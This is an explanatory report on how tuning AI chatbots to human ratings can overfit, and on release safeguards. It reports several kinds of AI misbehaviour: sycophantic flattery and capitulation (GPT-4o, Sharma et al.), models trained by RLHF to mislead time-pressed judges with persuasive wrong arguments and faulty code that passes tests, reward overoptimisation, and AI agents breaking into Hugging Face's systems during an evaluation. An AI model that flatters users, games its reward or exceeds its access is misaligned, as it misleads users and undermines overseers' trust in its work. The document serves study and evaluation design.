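Ratings can also shape a product without training. If the company has 20 versions of its chatbot and releases the one with the highest score, it has tuned to the panel by selection. Best-of-*n* sampling applies the same kind of selection to single answers. The model writes *n* answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

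### Noise, taste and reuse

Overfitting to raters means that a panel's scores improve, but other qualified raters' scores and real outcomes do not. People often confuse three causes of this, although detecting each one requires different evidence.

Noise comes from a limited set of ratings. One version of the chatbot may win because a pharmacist was in a generous mood when she marked it. If the panel marks the same answers again, that luck won't repeat, and with enough marks per answer it averages out.

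If all five pharmacists share a taste for answers that open with a summary and sound calm, they will prefer such answers every time. A thousand more marks from them would measure that taste more precisely but wouldn't remove it. The company can discover this taste only by asking people who don't share it or by finding out what happens to users.

Reusing the same test to choose or repair a chatbot can inflate its score even when the raters make no mistakes and have no personal preferences. Suppose 50 versions of the chatbot are equally good, and each gives an acceptable answer to 90 per cent of all questions. On a test of 300 questions, chance alone makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300), or 1.7 percentage points. The best of the 50 will score about 94 per cent, the figure the company announced. More pharmacists reading those 300 answers would confirm that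 score, because 94 per cent of the answers really are acceptable. On 300 new questions, the same version would score about 90 per cent. Repairing known failures can have the same effect. If the company writes a special instruction for each of the 18 rejected answers, the chatbot may pass all 300 questions but do no better on new ones.

More ratings from the same panel therefore repair only the noise.

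### Choosing the best of 100 chatbots

A simple calculation shows how much a shared taste can distort the result. Suppose each candidate's score is the sum of its true safety and the panel's taste for it, and that these are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is on average 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5 above the mean.

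Safety and taste contribute equally to the variation, so on average they contribute equally to the winner's lead. Only half of the 3.5, or about 1.8, is safety. If the company could select on safety alone, it would get 2.5. The general rule for this case is

*expected safety gain = score gain × variance of safety ÷ (variance of safety + variance of taste)*

If the ratings also contain noise that varies as much as the panel's taste, the winner's safety drops to 1.4. Collecting ten times as many ratings brings it back to 1.7. Infinitely many would bring it to 1.8, but no higher, because more ratings don't remove the effect of the panel's taste.

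A taste can also be rare and strong. Suppose a whole panel, like one psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues, wants an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI, and one candidate in 100 opens every answer with "I am an AI". The sentence might help someone who has begun to treat the chatbot as a therapist, but it is easy to skip and the advice below it stays the same, so it may protect no one. If the sentence adds about 10 points to a candidate's score, the taste has the same standard deviation as before, but any candidate with the sentence now beats every candidate without it, however unsafe the winner is.

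In this case, choosing from more candidates can make the result less safe. The best of 10 has an average safety of 1.4, because usually none of the 10 has the sentence and the safest one is chosen. The best of 100 has an average safety of 1.1, although its score is about 7.4 above the mean. With 1,000 candidates, average safety rises to about 1.5, because roughly ten have the sentence and the safest of those is chosen.

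Finally, a taste can run against safety. Raters may like reassurance, and reassuring answers may be slower to send people to hospital. If taste has a standard deviation of *τ* and a correlation of *ρ* with safety, the best of 100 has an expected safety of

*2.51 × (1 + ρτ) ÷ √(1 + τ² + 2ρτ)*

| The panel's taste | Winner's score above average | Winner's safety above average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
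| Independent of safety, equally variable | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Against safety (correlation −0.5), equally variable | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare and strong (one candidate in 100) | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Against safety (correlation −0.6), twice as variable | 4.0 | −0.3 |

In the last row, the company selects a chatbot that is less safe than one picked at random, yet it scores better than the chatbots selected in the harmless cases. A developer sees only the scores, so they could not tell that this chatbot is less safe.

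### Optimising against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a developer optimises harder against a reward model. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the raters. The researchers called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then tuned a language model against each proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

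The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. The tuned model was then getting worse by the standard the proxy was supposed to predict.

Gao and colleagues described the gold score, *R*, as a function of how far tuning had moved the model from its starting point. They measured this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and tuned models give to answers, and used its square root, *d*. For best-of-*n* sampling, they found

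*R = d(α − βd)*

and for reinforcement learning,

*R = d(α − β log d)*

In both formulas, *α* stands for the initial gain and *β* for the damage that builds up as *d* grows. In the first, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α* ÷ (2*β*) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. In the second, the score falls more slowly after its peak, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The distances in the two formulas aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement.

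For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*, which gives a *d* of 1.9 for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. The researchers chose their formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after all the results were known.

Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, which developers often use to prevent over-optimisation, worked no better than stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may depend on their settings.

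Their explanation for the fall resembles the case of the rare, strong taste. Ordinary independent noise cannot cause the fall, because with such noise a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may learn to score length highly, and tuning will then produce answers so long that length no longer helps.

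The experiment leaves out the panel's own mistakes. The gold model was right by definition, so the gold score could fall only because the proxy had learned it imperfectly. Real raters add a second gap, between what they choose and what is good for people. Gao and colleagues call the omission of this gap their main limitation. Even a reward model that predicted five pharmacists' choices perfectly would reproduce their preference for calm answers.

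Later work extended these results without closing that gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that skip the reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the truth. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

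In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much more comparisons help. A gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from which they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The achievable gain grew roughly with

*√(min(log M, K))*

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that the developer allows. If there are too few comparisons for the amount of tuning, further tuning won't help, and if the tuning is too timid, extra comparisons go to waste. The logarithm makes the returns on data very small. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log *M*) by only 1.4.

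The exact form of the law is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the law, explaining 99.0 per cent of the variation compared with 99.2 per cent. The researchers also used the highest gold score that each proxy reached, which shows what was possible but not when a developer should stop tuning. A company with human raters has no gold score to monitor. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work, so their law describes how well a proxy can learn a panel but does not show whether the panel is right.

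### Agreeing with the user

The best-known preference that a model can learn from ratings is a preference for agreement. Researchers call the result sycophancy, meaning that the model behaves in unwanted ways that win people's approval, for instance by endorsing a user's mistake. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of this fault.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) first showed that five assistants of the time behaved sycophantically. When users weakly suggested a wrong answer, LLaMA 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. When users questioned an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

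The researchers then looked for the cause in the ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train models to be helpful, and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model used these descriptions to predict which answer the human rater had chosen, and was correct 71.3 per cent of the time. Agreement with the user was among the features that best predicted the rater's choice. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

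Even a preference of a few points can matter, because tuning can apply it to every answer. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the preference model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human judgements and partly on judgements by AI. During reinforcement learning, the model being tuned became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's errors. But when the researchers used the preference model for best-of-*n* sampling from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' errors less often and deferred less often to wrong suggestions. Both behaviours became rarer still when the researchers instructed the preference model to favour truthful answers. The ratings had rewarded both truth and agreement, and the balance depended on the method and the starting model.

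In another test, the researchers produced sycophantic and truthful replies to 266 popular misconceptions. The preference model chose the sycophantic reply over a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it chose the sycophantic reply over a correction with an explanation 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers usually preferred the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and had no reason to feel flattered, but they had no internet access, and some found the false reply convincing. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, but heavy tuning also searches through many attempts.

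Sharma and colleagues noted that sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings could not be the only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) followed it through 13 saved versions of models from five families, from the earliest stage of training to release. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One is capitulation, in which a model drops its stated answer when the user objects. Capitulation was largely absent from base models, which have learned only to continue text, but present in every version that had gone through later training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

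This supports the view that developers train capitulation into their models. It doesn't show that ratings alone cause the capitulation, because later training also includes a stage in which the model imitates example answers.

Changing an answer is also not always a fault. If a user corrects the chatbot about her own dose, it should accept the correction. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy does not study how people perceive the behaviour it measures. A developer who tuned a model to stop changing its answers could make it too stubborn instead of too agreeable.

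### Wrong answers that more people accept

The most worrying outcome of tuning would be a model whose mistakes are harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers so they could compare raters' approval with correctness.

In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), chose between two possible answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, using a common form of RLHF. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can ask a question and choose the better of two anonymous answers.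 For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because the researchers had noticed that people usually check a program with a few easy tests.

They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs, without telling them whether an answer came from before or after training. The judges had 3 minutes for each reading answer and 10 for each program, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

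| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

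The models' correctness hardly changed. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong on 58.5 per cent of questions with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were not trying less hard, since they spent slightly more time on the programs and wrote slightly more tests after the models were trained.

The trained reading model invented or selected evidence more persuasively than the original model and kept to one line of argument, whereas the original sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests, which it had never seen. In one example, its program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's program, but the judges found the fault in the original model's program more easily because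 the code was tidier.

To find out whether RLHF itself was at fault, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

The reading results show that a second panel can miss overfitting. The judges had not supplied the ratings that trained the reward models, yet their approval rose too, and only the answer key revealed that the answers had not improved. Training had exploited a weakness that people in general have when they are short of time, so a fresh panel working under the same conditions would have made the same mistake.

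A grader's agreement with human judges on ordinary answers is weak evidence that it will agree with them on answers that training has shaped to score well. The programming reward's verdicts correlated with the judges' at 0.59, against 0.63 between one judge and another, so it came close to passing the equal-agreement test for graders. Yet training on that reward taught the model to write faulty programs that looked right.

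The study tested only two models, both small even by the standards of 2024. The judges had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which nobody can do carefully, and they were already wrong on more than 40 per cent of the reading questions before training. Specialists with an hour for each answer might have been misled much less often. A pharmacist with 200 answers to mark is somewhere between those specialists and the study's judges. Wen and colleagues did not vary the judges' ability or time, so the experiment can't show how much either would help.

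### Picking a winner by public vote

Chatbot Arena also ranks models by its users' votes, and developers use the ranking in their publicity. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accuse the site of letting a few large companies test variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before the release of Llama 4. The researchers examined 2 million contests involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. They also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, which developers can use for training.

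Several of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena, which runs the site, has its own reputation to defend. It replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It calls the effect of selection small, at about 11 points on the site's scale after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and says the effect shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It dismisses a simulated gain of 100 points, arguing that the researchers chose the simulation's key assumption, the spread of scores, arbitrarily.

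On this scale, a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6 per cent of contests, and a lead of 100 means winning 64 per cent. The operators' figure is plausible for what it measures. With 3,000 votes on evenly matched models, chance shifts a score by about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants should come out roughly 14 points too high. The effect is larger with fewer votes. One score that LMArena quotes had a margin of error of 27 points. At that precision, the best of 27 identical variants would look about 28 points better than it is.

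But this calculation assumes the variants are identical. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the operators' objection, says the simulated submissions were identical. In that case, the winner's whole lead is noise, and new votes remove it. Meta presumably made 27 variants because it expected them to differ. If one variant is more cheerful and voters like that, its lead reflects their taste, and new votes from the same kind of people will preserve it.

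LMArena's votes measure which model visitors to the site prefer after reading two answers, and collecting more votes can't establish whether that model is also more accurate or safer. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvement in the model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This is true if "best" means the model that visitors prefer.

The two sides also disagree about training on the site's data. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, and its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena points out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions judged by a language model, so the experiment does not show how human voters would have judged the model. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment does show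 that practising on questions from one source can greatly improve results on a test from the same source. Only a test on unrelated questions could show whether the model had also improved more generally.

LMArena agreed to mark a score as provisional if the developer has tested more than ten variants in parallel. The mark stays until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. This deals with the noise, but readers would still not know how many variants the winner had beaten. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was interested in that number, and complained that the operators' first public reply had not addressed the hidden scores at all.

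### How much safety survives the tuning

Tuning to ratings can still make a system safer. In the selection example, half of the winner's lead came from taste, but the winner was still 1.8 standard deviations safer than the average candidate. Gao and colleagues' gold score rose before it fell, so moderate tuning improved the model. In some of Sharma and colleagues' tests, even the preference model that sometimes favoured flattery reduced sycophancy.

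In OpenAI's check on sensitive conversations, the new GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o. Some of this improvement may reflect a taste common to the raters and OpenAI's guides. But taste is unlikely to account for all of it, since the guides cover things like affirming delusions, which few clinicians of any school would defend. If taste accounted for half of the improvement, a reduction of about 20 to 26 per cent would remain.

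Safety's share of a gain in score also changes as a product matures. Early on, candidates differ greatly in safety, so a panel that rejects dangerous answers mostly selects for safety. Once all the candidates avoid the obvious dangers, they differ mainly in style. Suppose the standard deviation of safety has shrunk from 1 to 0.3 while that of taste is still 1. Safety then accounts for 0.09 ÷ 1.09, or 8 per cent, of the variation in scores. The best of 100 candidates still scores 2.6 above average, but only 0.2 of that comes from safety. The company's first round of tuning may therefore have removed real dangers, while its last round may have improved little besides style.

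The company can estimate how much of its gain carries over to other raters. Suppose its own panel's acceptance rate rose from 94 to 99 per cent, while five pharmacists who had no part in the tuning accepted 93 per cent of the old version's answers and 96 per cent of the new version's. Then 3 of the 5 points, or 60 per cent, carried over. But with 300 new questions for each version, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the company would need many more questions to be confident that any of the gain carried over. Even a gain that carries over in full can be false, as Wen and colleagues' judges show, so the company still needs to check some of the newly accepted answers against medical evidence.

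## What else is needed before a system is released?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in tests and pleased the users who tried it first. The company began withdrawing the update three days after it had reached everyone. The new version flattered people, agreed with them too readily, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May.

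The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions and checked it for safety risks. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. The results on the test questions were generally good, and users seemed to like the update. OpenAI also has experienced model designers talk to each new model, which staff call a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy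 for a while, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company weighed the good results against the unease of a few testers and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

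OpenAI then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to let volunteers try some models before launch, and to publish the known limitations of minor updates.

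The model passed on its aggregate ratings even though a few testers had informally judged it odd, and OpenAI had no procedure for turning that judgement into a test before launch. This doesn't show that expert intuition is better than statistics. The testers sensed a problem without diagnosing it, and OpenAI picked out their remarks after it knew the outcome. It has not said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. The A/B test was designed to measure whether people liked the new version, and it may have done so accurately.

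### Fresh raters and fresh questions

A developer can guard against overfitting to raters by keeping some raters and some cases out of tuning. When the medicines company tried this with 300 new questions per version, the gain was smaller than its margin of error. Suppose it repeats the comparison by having both versions answer the same 1,000 new questions. It gives the shuffled, unlabelled answers to its usual panel and to a second panel of five new pharmacists. To keep the arithmetic simple, each panel gives one verdict per answer.

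| Who marked, and on which questions | Old version accepted | New version accepted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual panel, the 300 questions used in tuning | 94% | 99% | 5 points |
| Usual panel, 1,000 new questions | 93% | 97% | 4 points |
| Fresh panel, the same 1,000 new questions | 93% | 96% | 3 points |

The gain falls by 1 point when the usual panel marks answers to new questions, which suggests that some of the repairs worked only on the old questions. It falls by another point when new pharmacists mark the same answers, and that point may have reflected the usual panel's taste. The other 3 points remained.

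How certain this is depends on how often the two versions' results differ. Suppose the fresh panel rejected both versions' answers to 25 questions, only the old version's answer to 45, and only the new version's answer to 15. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of questions on which only one version failed, and *n* is the number of questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is

*1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = 1.96 × √(60 − 0.9) ÷ 1,000 = 0.015*

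The gain is therefore 3 points, give or take 1.5. The company can be fairly confident that some of the improvement would hold for other pharmacists, but each one-point loss is too small to distinguish from chance. The 15 questions on which the new version did worse should be read closely whatever the overall gain, because one of them could involve a fatal dose.

At five minutes an answer, each pharmacist needs 167 hours to mark all 2,000. The company can use a fresh panel only once for this purpose, because it begins tuning to these pharmacists too as soon as it repairs the answers they rejected. Fresh pharmacists can also miss the errors that the usual panel misses, as Wen and colleagues' judges showed, so recruiting them from other workplaces and giving them more time helps.

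### How to reuse a test

Most companies can't afford new test questions for every version, so they reuse old ones. Choosing the best of many versions on the same test inflates the chosen version's score, and the risk of inflation grows when developers use each result to decide what to try next.

Suppose the company has 300 yes-or-no questions about whether two medicines are safe together, and 101 programs that answer at random. The best program will score about 57 per cent by luck, but the company can get a higher score by combining all the programs. It first reverses every answer from those that scored below half, which makes the programs on average about 2.3 percentage points better than guessing on these questions. It then takes a majority vote of all 101. The small advantages add up, and the vote gets about 68 per cent right. On new questions the vote will get only about 50 per cent right,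 because the programs still answer at random.

Developers don't do this deliberately, but keeping every change that raises the score and combining the survivors has a similar effect. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). A holdout is a set of cases that nobody uses to build the system, and their method lets a developer consult one many times. For the medicines company, it would work like this:

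1. The company divides its questions at random into a working set, which the engineers may study, and a holdout, which only a program can read.
2. For each new version of the chatbot, the program calculates a score on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, say 4 points with a little random variation, the program reports only the working-set score. The engineers learn that the holdout roughly agrees and nothing more.
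4. If the scores differ by more than that, the version has probably overfitted to the working set. The program reports the holdout score with a small random amount added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of such reports.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering and the company has to collect a new holdout.

Feldman (2015), in *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting*, reduces the method to two ideas, revealing nothing about the holdout data and adding a little noise to each result. The noise hides the effect of any single question, so the engineers can't work out which questions to aim at. The budget also acts as a warning, since the method could tell users when they are using up a dataset's validity (*New algorithm aimed at combating science's reproducibility problem*, 2015).

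Even a reusable holdout is soon exhausted if it is small. According to *The Generic Holdout*, when each question put to a dataset depends on earlier results, the number of questions the dataset can safely be used to answer grows only in proportion to its size. With a reusable holdout, the number grows with the square of the size, so doubling the holdout quadruples the number of safe uses.

The method also takes much less work when the answers are fixed in advance, because a program can score a yes or a no at once. Every new version of a chatbot writes new text, which somebody has to rate. In practice the company would use an automated grader, and the holdout can't reveal the grader's mistakes or a preference that the pharmacists share. The company could instead follow a simpler rule that takes less work, which is to check the holdout at most three times per release, log each check, and publish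 the number of checks with the score.

### Evaluators from outside the company

A developer that runs its own check chooses the cases, the raters, the comparison and the figures it publishes. Even an honest one will tend to make these choices in its own favour. OpenAI, itself a developer, argues in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that third-party assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots.

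Outside testers have usually tested a finished model shortly before release. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that this is too late. That July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. A test of the final version could not have caught a problem that arose so much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, also argued that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. It wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo was preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but its point about timing is still valid.

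Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert efforts to control them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the other tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce's task is the closest to validating a check, because it will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations of alignment.

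The assessors have less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

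Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI admits METR's assessment is less extensive than the one METR proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article quotes the terms accurately enough for readers to judge them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but insists that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. That seems fair. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which will help readers decide how much to trust a clean report.

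Anthropic made a similar commitment and is giving six METR employees access much like that of its own risk team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The access excludes user data, legal material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't forbid publication but can ask METR to redact information in categories agreed beforehand.

Money can also compromise an evaluator's independence. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it access and computing credits. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic pays directly and already runs a joint business group with. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator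 shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses.

A developer can also stop giving outside testers access when that access is voluntary. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together on earlier models.

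Even with good access, evaluators can run short of time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, Mother Jones reports, and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix flaws before assessors publish them. This delay protects users if criminals could exploit a flaw, but without a time limit the company could release a system before explaining what the assessors found.

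Most of these assessments concern whether powerful models act against their developers' wishes, rather than whether a chatbot gives good advice, but the medicines company can still copy the useful terms. It could pay a university pharmacy department a fixed fee, whatever the result, to choose the questions, recruit the raters and publish the findings by an agreed date. The department would need to understand how the public will use the chatbot, and the company might have to share confidential details to explain that. Having an independent department run the test would not make it more like real use.

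### Trials that measure outcomes

A trial compares people who have the system with people who don't, so it can show what happens to people after they read an answer, which neither a fresh panel nor an outside one can do. It also catches errors that all the experts share. Trials tend to be slow and large, as the Penda Health trial in Nairobi was.

Suppose 2 per cent of people who look up a question about medicines in the usual way go on to take a dangerous combination, and the company hopes its chatbot will reduce this to 1.5 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the number of people in each group must be about

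*7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates. That gives 7.84 × 0.0344 ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800 people per group. By the time a company has followed up 21,600 people, it may have replaced the chatbot twice.

A smaller trial could measure a more common outcome, such as whether people can say afterwards what they should do about their tablets. This would catch misunderstandings, but people who understand an answer may still not act on it. Short-term measures have a similar limit in education, where a student who scores higher on a homework assignment may remember less months later. When OpenAI announced a set of tools for studying AI in schools, it acknowledged that current research shows promising signs for students' performance but not the full picture of how AI affects learning over time.

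Requiring a trial makes sense when a system could do serious harm or when its maker claims that it improves people's health. For a minor update to a well-studied product, the company can limit the number of people exposed and watch what happens.

### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users, looks for problems, and expands the release only if it finds none. This can reveal problems that appear in real use but not in test cases. OpenAI said in its first account that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If it had given the April update to 1 per cent of them for a week, the harmful behaviour would have reached about 5 million people.

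But the update did go through a small A/B test, which made OpenAI more confident. A trial stage helps only if the company is looking for the relevant failure. The medicines company could have a pharmacist read a random sample of conversations every week, along with every conversation that mentions an overdose, pregnancy or a small child. It could also keep some users on the old version for comparison. To rule out a rate of dangerous answers above 1 in 1,000, someone would have to read about 3,000 conversations, by the 3/*n* rule.

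Monitoring finds problems that nobody thought to test for, which is how OpenAI discovered the extent of the sycophancy. However, users are at risk until a problem is found and fixed, and some failures leave no trace in the conversation. Someone who has taken a dangerous combination of drugs on the chatbot's advice may not come back to complain. The company therefore needs a way for doctors and families to report harm, and an old version it can restore within hours. Restoring one took OpenAI about a day, with staff who had done it before. Reading conversations also intrudes on users' privacy, so the company should ask permission and remove names.

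### Thresholds, and who can delay a release

A pass mark fixed in advance has to be precise, or a company that has already announced a launch date can choose whichever interpretation allows the launch. Suppose the company requires 95 per cent of a chatbot's answers to be acceptable, and a new panel accepts 96 per cent of 1,000. The margin of error is 1.2 points, so the true rate could be as low as 94.8 per cent. The chatbot passes if the rule applies to the score and fails if it applies to the lower end of the margin. The company also needs a separate limit for dangerous answers, because a chatbot can meet the overall pass mark even if one of its answers could kill someone.

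Thresholds are hard to choose well at first. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) discusses AI companies' "if-then commitments", which are promises to take specific precautions if a model reaches a given level of capability. He admits that many are vague and poorly justified, but defends publishing them early and revising them often, because waiting for mature research could take decades. The argument is reasonable as long as a company revises its thresholds between releases. If it revises them after seeing a new model's scores, they no longer constrain the decision to release that model.

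A threshold covers only what someone thought to measure. For everything else, experienced people need the authority to delay a release over a concern they can't yet quantify. That authority would have helped with GPT-4o, but it can also delay sound updates. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of faulty updates and 20 per cent of sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would delay 6 of the 10 faulty ones and 18 of the 90 sound ones, so three-quarters of the delays would be unnecessary. They would also let the other 4 faulty updates through.

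Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a delay lasts. If a tester's objection delays release by a week, during which the team has to turn "slightly off" into a specific test, catching 6 failures seems worth 18 wasted weeks over 100 updates. A permanent veto would be much harder to justify on such evidence. The tester should not report to the manager responsible for the launch date, and whoever overrules an objection should sign a written reason. The same procedure would suit the one pharmacist in five who flags a rare interaction.

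### What the law requires

Several of these safeguards appear in official rules, but only some of the rules are binding. Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must test it before putting it on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the company has defined beforehand. The Act also requires monitoring after release. It doesn't prescribe a panel of experts or a pass mark. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties to evaluate them since August 2025.

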